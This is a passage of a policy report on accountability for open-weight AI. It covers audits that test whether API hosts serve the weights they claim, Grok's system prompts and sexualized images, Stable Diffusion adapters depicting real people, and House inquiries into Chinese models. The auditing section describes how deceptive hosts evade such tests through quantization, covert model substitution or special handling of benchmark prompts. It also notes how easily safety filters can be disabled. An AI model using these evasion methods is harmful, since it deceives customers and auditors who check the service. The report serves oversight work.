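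Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a reference copy that runs the published weights, with the same settings. The auditor then calculates how far apart the two collections of answers are, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

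Here x and x′ are two independent answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are two from the host, and E is the average over many such pairs. The kernel, k, scores how similar two answers are. The formula compares the similarity of answers within each source to the similarity between the sources. If the host serves the reference model unchanged, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and the kernel is 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. The reference copy answers yes 80 percent of the time, and the host 60 percent.

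- Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two host answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- A reference answer and a host answer match with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. With this kernel, the result always equals the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, here 0.2² for yes and 0.2² for no.

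An audit has only a sample of answers, so chance alone will usually produce some difference. To find out how much, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew two samples from the reference copy and measured the difference between them. A host fails if the difference between its sample and the reference copy's is larger than almost all of these.

Exact matching is also impractical for long answers, which are hardly ever identical, so Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting models that they had quantized or watermarked. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

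In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each a single model at a single host, across four Llama models and nine companies. They failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and 11 of the 31 failed. Perplexity, which later released R1 1776, failed every test. On one task, its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimization that would change the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper, no host saw the results before publication.

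Hosts sometimes fail because they implemented a setting incorrectly, so a failure does not show that a host was cheating. It also does not show that the host's answers were worse, because the size of the discrepancy correlated only moderately with accuracy on coding problems.

Tests like this are among the best arguments for open weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and anyone could do one because Meta had published the reference weights. Customers of a closed model can compare the developer's service with the same service a month earlier, or a reseller's service with the developer's, but they have no independent copy of the model to check the developer's service against.

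### What the audits miss

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites research showing that a deceptive host can evade detection by quantizing a model, substituting another one at random, or treating benchmark questions differently from ordinary ones. The paper's own test ranks each of the host's answers among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the host is honest, the ranks should spread out evenly.

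A host may also send only some requests to a substitute model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of queries an auditor needs to detect this as ln(1/δ)/(εq), where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that a substitute's answer is recognizable, and δ is how much risk of missing the fraud the auditor will accept. If a host diverts one request in ten and half of the substitute's answers are recognizable, an auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk needs about 60 queries. If only one answer in fifty is recognizable, the auditor needs about 1,500. Quantized copies can be hard to recognize, and the paper's success with them depended on the model and the prompts. The paper could not detect small changes in temperature at all.

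*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' method to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. At one of them, both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

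*API-TAIL* (October 2026) is better at detecting small amounts of substitution. It drew on 143,955 responses, and most of its honest and substitute endpoints were commercial services for open-weight models. When a host diverted 10 percent of requests to a substitute, the method had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in no more than 6.9 percent of tests at any of the 26 honest endpoints.

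To limit false alarms, *API-TAIL* tolerates differences caused by host choices it treats as legitimate, including the temperature and the default system prompt. This makes sense for a customer checking whether a host supplies the model it advertised. But the housing office could pass such a test by using exactly the model it claimed to use, while its system prompt instructed the model to discourage tenants from complaining.

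Operators can also hide a change of model by adjusting the prompt or editing the answers afterward, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes. The paper adds that many other verification methods need access that hosted services do not give. To learn what instructions a service uses, an auditor generally has to ask the operator or have the legal power to demand them.

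### Grok's weights were a generation or more old

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, has published weights and also some of its instructions. Its chatbot, Grok, has its own app and website and also replies to people on X, Musk's social network.

xAI first released Grok's weights in March 2024, The Verge reported. This model, Grok-1, had not yet gone through the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In August 2025 the company released Grok 2, which xAI's *Grok 2* download page describes as "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024". By then Grok 4 was already available, even to some users who did not pay, according to Analytics India Magazine.

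Musk promised at the time to release Grok 3 in about six months. He repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Even on schedule, the release would have come a year late for anyone studying the live service, because xAI had introduced Grok 3 in February 2025. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gives July 9, 2026, as the date of Grok 4.5's public launch.

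Few people could run even the old model, Grok 2. Its files take up about 500 gigabytes, and Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* (Musk calls the model Grok 2.5) says a full installation needs eight graphics processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. The license allows research and noncommercial use but forbids using Grok 2 to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found no training code and no information about the training data.

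xAI has a commercial reason for the delay, since competitors could copy a current model. Old weights are also useful for some purposes. A historian of AI could study how Grok 2 handled political questions in 2024, and a small company could build on it under the license. But someone who found no political slant in Grok 2 would have learned very little about what Grok was telling people on X in 2026.

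### What the prompts revealed

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in replies to X users who had not asked about it. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt. It then published its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and said it would continue to do so. Of the major AI companies that The Verge checked, only xAI and Anthropic had made their system prompts public. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI for this and found no such transparency for Google DeepMind's or Meta's main models.

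An earlier unauthorized change had led Grok to censor political content. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. A single employee was therefore able to change what Grok told its users without touching the weights. Nobody could have discovered either change by examining a published model, however recent.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI again blamed the system prompt, including a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison could not find this line in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

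The same post shows how little outsiders can establish on their own. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first treated this as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display error. Another user got a prompt out of it, but Willison could not tell whether it was Grok 4 Heavy's own or ordinary Grok 4's, which the model might have found by searching the web.

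Publishing prompts did help in one case that month. Users who asked Grok 4 for its opinion found that it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI acknowledged the problem and posted the new instructions on GitHub. Willison could point to the most important line, an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis". Readers could see what xAI said it had changed and then test whether Grok behaved differently.

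This kind of transparency lasts only as long as the company keeps it up. In September 2026, xAI's list of GitHub repositories showed that the company had last updated its published prompts on November 18, 2025, before it released Grok 4.5 and before Grok's worst scandal.

Musk has continued to offer openness when his products are criticized. In July 2026, after researchers reported that xAI's coding assistant had uploaded users' private code, he promised to publish all of X's code "with no exceptions". He gave no timeline, and Mullick (2026) notes in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* that researchers had complained that earlier releases omitted important AI components.

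### The sexualized images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X discovered that Grok could turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a picture of that person undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualized images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the group's figure of 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

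Users discovered the problem by using Grok, and the published weights played no part. The two models xAI had released were both language models, so researchers had no copy of the image generator to examine. Even with a copy, they would have had no proven way to compare it with the live service, because Gao and colleagues had left tests of image generators to future research. Evidence about the problem's causes came partly from internal documents, which Vergnolle cites as showing that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

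Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5, 2026, gave it until January 9 to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on January 12. According to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*, Ofcom announced on January 15 that X had told it about measures taken in response. Ofcom also sent X legally binding demands for information, backed by fines for failing to answer accurately and on time. These demands gave Ofcom access to facts about the live service that it could not have learned by downloading the model's weights.

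However, Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, only the spread of Grok's images on X. In an update on February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers pornography, search services and services on which users share content with each other. The same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened an investigation into how X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok.

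The European Commission began its own investigation on January 26. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether it sent the Commission a report on them before launch. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

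It is hard to say how much the regulators changed Grok. X reported its first measures ten days after Ofcom made contact, which suggests the pressure had some effect. But journalists, campaigners and other governments were pressing the company at the same time, and Ofcom said only that X "has said" it took measures. The results were also incomplete. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok would still sexualize pictures of people even when users said those people had not consented. It also mentions new restrictions on Grok in October.

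The clearest link between a regulator's complaint and a change appears in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom staff discovered that some users who had not verified their age could get around X's restrictions on pornography. Ofcom raised this with X, which fixed it immediately. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

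As of October 14, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law on illegal content. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to block the site in Britain. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on nudification apps took effect. Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions are the best answer when regulators have not yet enforced the existing ones.

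These regulators come much closer to public oversight than anything xAI has published on GitHub. They act for the public, can compel disclosure, can penalize the company, and answer to elected governments or parliaments. They have also been slow, and there is little evidence that they made Grok safer. Published weights would not have given them more authority, but a current copy of the image generator could have let independent researchers test xAI's safeguards before the launch and check afterward whether the company kept its promises.

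### Running a private copy

Someone who dislikes Grok's political answers can run Grok 2 with different instructions, which xAI employees cannot change. xAI could make this option more useful by releasing newer models. But, as with the housing chatbot, a private copy does not help people affected by somebody else's service.

In July 2026 a British member of Parliament, Jess Asato, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok to stop it from making sexualized images of her. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as a test of an AI company's liability for what its model produces. If Asato ran her own copy of Grok, she could make it refuse requests for such images, but anyone else could still send her photograph to the copy xAI runs.

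She would not necessarily be safer either if xAI published its current image generator. Researchers could look for weaknesses in it, but people who wanted to make such images could run it privately and remove any safeguards. A court can at least order xAI to change a service the company still controls.

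## Stable Diffusion: private variants and who restrained them

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. People run and alter it on their own computers, so a court could not solve the same problem here by ordering one company to act. Since the release, the developer, a hosting site, payment companies and legislators have each tried to limit the use of such models to make pictures of real people without their consent.

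### One model and its add-ons

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, it needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers had. The software came with a safety classifier, a separate program that removed unwanted images. Stability AI noted that users could readily adjust the classifier, and they could also switch it off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call safeguards of this kind trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

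Users soon wanted pictures that the original model drew badly, such as a particular cartoon character or style of painting. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights and produces another file as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of a table of weights W, where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. B could be 1,000 by 8 and A could be 8 by 1,000, for a total of 16,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many. A user can share these extra numbers as a small file, called an adapter, with anyone who has the original model.

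Civitai, a website launched in November 2022, became the best-known place to share adapters. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 231,252 models there, about 221,000 of them adapters. Creators had tagged half of the models "character" and a third "anime". Over two years, the share of images that the site's moderation system classed as unsuitable for a general audience rose from 41 to 80 percent.

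### Counting models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the variants made to depict real people. Civitai let creators label their uploads, and the researchers found that models labelled "Celebrity" were almost always made to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Through the site's API, they collected all 34,439 models with that label up to the end of 2024, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. Wagner and Cetinic found a similar number, 33,804 adapters, using the site's own "person of interest" flag, so the count is probably about right.

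Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a model family that the company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The variants came from Civitai and Hugging Face, and the researchers left out those that hardly anyone downloaded. They read each variant's name and description to judge whether it was meant to depict a real person. About 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants were, and 29 percent of the Flux variants. Of these roughly 2,080 models, 96 percent depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

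Most of the people depicted in the hundred most downloaded models were actors or musicians, but the "Celebrity" label was used loosely. More than a thousand models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Private individuals are also at risk because making an adapter takes only a small number of photographs and a consumer-grade computer.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images. They inferred each model's purpose from its tags and description. About 15 percent of the "Celebrity" models had a suggestive tag. Very few had an explicit one, but Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The study therefore shows how many tools for depicting real people were available on the site, but it cannot show how many abusive images people made with them. It also missed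 every model that people kept to themselves or shared privately. Hawkins did the research while working at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image generators, but the counts come from public data that others can check.

### What the developer could do

Stability AI's first means of control was the license, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). CompVis is a research group that helped create the model, and "RAIL" stands for "Responsible AI License". The license forbids using the model to harass or defame people or to break the law. Anyone who shares a derivative must impose the same restrictions, and users are accountable for what they generate. The license also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this has little practical effect on a file on a home computer. To enforce the terms, Stability AI would have had to find out what someone was doing in private and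 sue. A woman whose face appeared in harassing pictures was not a party to the license and probably could not have enforced it herself.

Stability AI did not see itself as in charge of what people made with its models. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement for a committee of the US House of Representatives, the company compared its models to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, and wrote that "the user ultimately determines the content and usage of any generated material". That is accurate, and it is also why people who appear in a picture without having asked to get little help from the developer.

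Stability AI has more control over the services it runs itself. According to its *Stable Safety* page, the company filters prompts and images on those services and can suspend users. It also removes unsafe images from the training data of models it develops alone. Removing these images gives downloaded copies some protection, but Hawkins and colleagues expect the effect to be limited because fine-tuning is so easy.

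In July 2025 the company went further and banned all sexually explicit content. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies even to people who run the weights themselves, but the penalty it names is losing access to the company's products and services. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) shows that the ban changed little. Civitai stopped offering 563 add-ons and other derivatives in its online image generator but left them available for download, and it removed fewer than 6,000 images. The new policy did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, older versions that Hawkins and colleagues had found to be the most popular on Hugging Face. The 2022 license grants an irrevocable right to copy and modify the model, so the company probably could no longer impose new terms on the models people used most.

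Throughout, Stability AI answered to its investors and customers. It could tighten or loosen these rules without asking anyone the pictures depicted.

### What the hosting site could do

Civitai could delete a model, ban its uploader, and decide what its own generator would run. For two and a half years it used these powers sparingly. Its rules prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site, but Hawkins and colleagues found that they did not clearly prohibit models that could make such pictures, as long as the sample images were decent. People could ask the site to remove models of themselves, but only if they knew the models existed. Civitai also rewarded makers of celebrity models with a leaderboard, and users could tip them in the site's currency, though tips for all these models totaled only about $1,500.

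Civitai reversed its policy on May 22, 2025, when its *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, whatever its purpose. The news site 404 Media reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

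The ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and Civitai had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organized to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under generic names. Hugging Face did not answer the reporter's questions. Its rules were open to interpretation, since 404 Media found nothing in them that explicitly forbade models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a clause against content published without the consent of the people it represents. Either way, someone who had persuaded Civitai to delete a model of her would have had to find the copy on Hugging Face and then ask that company to remove it too.

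### What payment companies could do

Civitai changed its rules mainly because it was losing credit card payments. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that the site's card processor was about to stop serving it. The processor then left a day early, without warning. Civitai planned to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers in the meantime. It said it had to ban depictions of real people to continue talks with new payment partners, and it had to complete that change within the week.

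404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* covers an earlier round of rules that Civitai adopted under the same pressure, when it also stopped creators from earning money on the likenesses of real people. Payment companies were in effect regulating the site. They had no official authority over AI models, but they could refuse to do business with Civitai, and that pressure changed its rules within days after years of criticism had failed to.

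It's hard to separate the payment companies' influence from the law's. Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The payment companies may have been worried about the same laws.

The result is not public oversight, even if people welcome it. A payment company answers to its shareholders and to the banks and card networks it works with. It does not have to hear from the people depicted or from artists who lose their work, or explain where it draws the line. In this case, the ban also covered harmless pictures. Civitai said that it applied to fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. 404 Media found that the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. Payment companies have also been inconsistent. According to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual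 Porn*, Stripe refused to serve the adult industry while handling payments for websites that produced nonconsensual AI pornography. Payment companies also have no control over someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, signed on May 19, 2025, was the first of these restraints to come from an elected body. It immediately criminalized knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether authentic or synthetic, as IAPP's *Take It Down Act* explains. A second part, which took effect a year later, requires platforms to give people a way to report such images and to remove an image and its known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

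The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the second part. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If a platform does not act within the 48 hours, the person can complain through a government website, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how. She doesn't need to know anything about AI models to do this. The FTC answers to Congress and the president, and so indirectly to voters. Neither Civitai nor its card processor offered her anything comparable.

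But the Act covers images, so it does not forbid training or sharing an adapter of a real person. Nor does it ban a picture that its maker never publishes. The person depicted has to find an image before she can ask for its removal. A new image made with the same adapter is not an identical copy, so she has to make another request. As with Grok on X, the law is strongest where a company runs a service that the authorities can identify.

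### The EU ban

The European Union has also banned nudification apps. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added the ban to the AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the package through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". The package came into force on July 27, 2026, and the ban has applied since December 2.

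The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes a ban on placing AI systems on the EU market if they are meant to create nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or if they lack reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to deployers. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce the AI Act, and they answer to governments and parliaments that voters can replace.

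The second prohibition could matter most for open image models, because it applies to developers who never intended the harm. It is unclear what counts as "reasonable" when users can remove a filter or train around it. The ban also probably doesn't cover someone who makes such pictures at home with an old copy of Stable Diffusion, because the AI Act's general definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes, though other laws may apply. It is too early to have evidence of how the authorities will use their new power.

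### Why many private decisions don't make a collective one

Before legislators acted, Stability AI had chosen a license, thousands of users had chosen what to train, Civitai had chosen what to host, and a payment processor had chosen its customers. There are two problems with seeing this as a kind of distributed democracy in which no single party decides for everyone.

The people who chose to make and share variants of Stable Diffusion were mostly not the people hurt by them. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users uploaded all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, and that one of them uploaded 975. Wagner and Cetinic used language models to identify the people in their own collection from the same site and counted 8,243 individuals. A woman among them had no say in whether a stranger trained an adapter on her photographs.

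Nothing combines the choices of the people who run a model into a decision that binds them all. A rule passed by a town's voters applies even to those who voted against it. But if 99 percent of the people who run a model keep a restriction, the other 1 percent can still drop it, and anyone who wants the unrestricted version can get it from them.

Suppose 500 deployers run copies of a model, and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping a certain restriction. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. At least one will therefore almost certainly drop the restriction, even though each is very likely to keep it. On average, five will drop it.

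The calculation assumes that deployers decide independently, but real deployers often copy one another or rely on the same supplier. If the 500 used five hosts, and each host decided for all of its customers with the same 0.99 probability, the chance that the restriction survived everywhere would be 0.99^5, or about 95 percent. Civitai's card processor had this kind of effect, since its withdrawal led to the deletion of tens of thousands of models made by many people. In such cases, assuming independence makes the restriction look much more fragile than it is. The assumption can also make the restriction look too secure. If even one deployer is determined to drop it, the probability that all of them keep it is zero.

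Whether "all" is the right standard also depends on the harm. A single public copy of a model of a particular woman may be enough to harm her. If the restriction is instead that a chatbot for tenants must not guess at legal deadlines, the harm depends on how many tenants get a bad answer, so five careless deployers with few users would do limited harm.

### The case for variety

The same arithmetic supports the best reply from defenders of open models. Suppose that each of 500 independent groups has only a 1 percent chance of adapting a model to some neglected need, such as a rare language or an unfashionable style of drawing. There is then a 99.3 percent chance that at least one of them does so. If a single provider controlled the model and saw no profit in the need, it would go unmet for everyone. Casper and colleagues write mostly about risks, but they also say that use without central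 control is key to the benefits of open weights. Wagner and Cetinic credit adapters with giving artists unprecedented opportunities. Most of the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined were neither sexual in purpose nor models of real people.

This is a good reason not to give one company, or one regulator, control over every use of a model. A painter who trains an adapter on her own work doesn't need public approval. The argument is weaker when the person choosing the use is not the one it harms, because then one willing deployer out of 500 can hurt somebody else. A public body can forbid a few such uses and allow the rest, which is roughly what the EU has tried to do. Civitai's ban, which came out of a negotiation with payment companies, removed many harmless uses along with the abusive ones.

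### Family trees of models

Stable Diffusion adapters are a small part of a much larger population of models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analyzed all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Developers can record which model theirs came from, and the researchers used these records to draw family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM's Granite series. Eighteen models derive directly from it: five fine-tuned versions and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen have derivatives of their own, but the tree runs to five generations and 147 models. Developers outside IBM contributed many of them.

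The researchers then compared the license of each parent with that of its child. The licenses differed in 15 percent of about 320,000 pairs, and most of the changes were from restrictive or commercial licenses to more open ones. Google's Gemma license, for example, lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a descendant of a Gemma model had a different license, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms. Models also tend to lose the license that Stable Diffusion came with, although it too requires its restrictions to carry over. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal enforcement. Some of the changes may have been lawful or careless, but the next user sees only the new license.

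*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) seems to find the opposite, that licenses with acceptable use policies are replacing open ones. But it measures downloads, while Laufer and colleagues compare parent models with the models derived from them. Both findings can be true if the most popular models come with use restrictions and many of their less popular descendants drop them.

Documentation also tends to get shorter as models are modified. On Hugging Face, a "model card" describes a model's purpose, development and risks. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. Around 30 percent of derivative models have a card labeled as automatically generated, so an investigator who wants to know why a fourth-generation model behaves as it does may find documentation that no person wrote. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification make it harder to determine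 who is accountable for a harm.

The family trees also complicate the case for variety. Large original models tend to list many languages, while their fine-tuned descendants usually list one or a few, and the shift is overwhelmingly toward English. Developers chose these labels themselves on an American platform, so the labels may understate what people do elsewhere. Still, they suggest that independent developers mostly serve needs that the market already serves well.

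Laufer and colleagues could trace only the relationships that developers chose to record. Someone who re-uploads a deleted model of a real person under a generic name has a strong reason not to record the model it was built from.

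## Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash: tracing open models inside commercial products

Laufer and colleagues' family trees include only models uploaded to Hugging Face. A company that builds a downloaded model into a product usually uploads nothing, so the public record tends to stop just before the model starts to affect customers.

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. Both chairmen want American companies to depend less on China, and the report partly argues for that. But they also obtained facts about these companies that nobody could have learned by downloading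 a model.

### What the committees asked

In a letter of April 29, 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee asked Airbnb to name every Chinese model it was using or testing, what each one did and where it ran. They asked whether Airbnb had checked the weights for backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off), what it knew about the training data, which companies handled customers' data, and how much of that data each model had processed each month. They also requested internal comparisons with models from other countries, and gave Airbnb two weeks to reply.

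The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee wrote to Anysphere the same day. They asked why it had chosen a Chinese base model for one of its products and which alternatives it had considered. They also requested its internal messages about whether and when to tell users, customers, investors or regulators where the model came from.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee followed with a letter to DoorDash on July 31. They asked for an inventory of every Chinese model the company had evaluated or used since January 2025, including the exact version, any quantization, the host, and the source of the files. They also asked who was responsible for deciding whether to keep using a model after new allegations about its developer.

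The letters were requests, not subpoenas, but all three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees did not ask Airbnb or DoorDash whether they told the public which models they used. They also did not ask in any of the letters how a customer could challenge something a model had done.

### What Airbnb and DoorDash were running

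Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The second model may still affect a guest who insists on talking to a person, if the employee relies on its summary.

DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang had posted on X in July that the company's code-review system sent difficult tasks to an American model and easier ones to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. DoorDash said this arrangement cost less than the pair of Anthropic models it replaced and scored higher on the company's own coding benchmark. The committees learned that DoorDash's use of Chinese models went well beyond code review. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models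 from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had replied to the committees' concerns in May, saying that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba and that no Chinese company had access to its data (Bloomberg, *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). In November the company added that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a few Chinese ones, through approved American providers (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). DoorDash and Airbnb both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none. None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment on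 the finished report (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

Chesky's point about data is largely right. An open-weight model on an American server does not send anything to its developer merely because the developer is Chinese, and the committees accepted that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk. But his answer did not address whether guests knew which model was handling their complaints.

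### How a developer identified Cursor's base model

On March 19, 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, a coding model for Cursor, and advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence". It said it had made the model through "continued pre-training of a base model combined with reinforcement learning", which means it trained an existing model on more text and then rewarded it for good results on tasks. Anysphere did not name the base model.

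Cursor runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to a server. Within hours of the launch, an independent developer examining this traffic found an internal model identifier indicating that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January. Anysphere then confirmed the origin, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". The committees took their account of the discovery from press coverage and a Medium post, but Anysphere's confirmation settles which base model it used. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report also cites a technical report in which Anysphere describes the base model.

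The discovery depended on a label that Anysphere could easily have changed. Without that label, Gao and colleagues' statistical test, which checks whether a host serves the published weights, would not have been enough. Because Anysphere had trained the model further, the test could have shown that Composer 2 differed from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but not that it was derived from it.

Cursor had more than a million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers at the time, including over half of the Fortune 500. Some of those customers presumably had policies about Chinese software, but they could not apply them to Composer 2 until an outsider inspected the traffic.

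### How a model's origin gets lost

A company can download an open-weight model without signing a contract with its developer, and often without paying. The company or its contractor may fine-tune the model. The company then gives it a new name and puts it behind an interface that returns only answers. A second company that builds this product into its own may know only the new name. Investigators can check whether two files are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from each file. But changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so hashes cannot connect a modified model to its original.

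The chairmen write that each such product carries "the original model's training and behavior without disclosing its origin". The American revisions of R1 showed that the claim about behavior is too strong. But some of the original behavior may survive, and a customer who does not know the model's origin has no reason to look for that behavior.

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call this problem the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a participant in a supply chain can no longer see the others. When Composer 2 came out, a business using it could see Anysphere's involvement but not Moonshot's. Moonshot cannot tell from a download what someone will build. An Airbnb guest usually sees only Airbnb, even though Alibaba trained the model and another company may run it.

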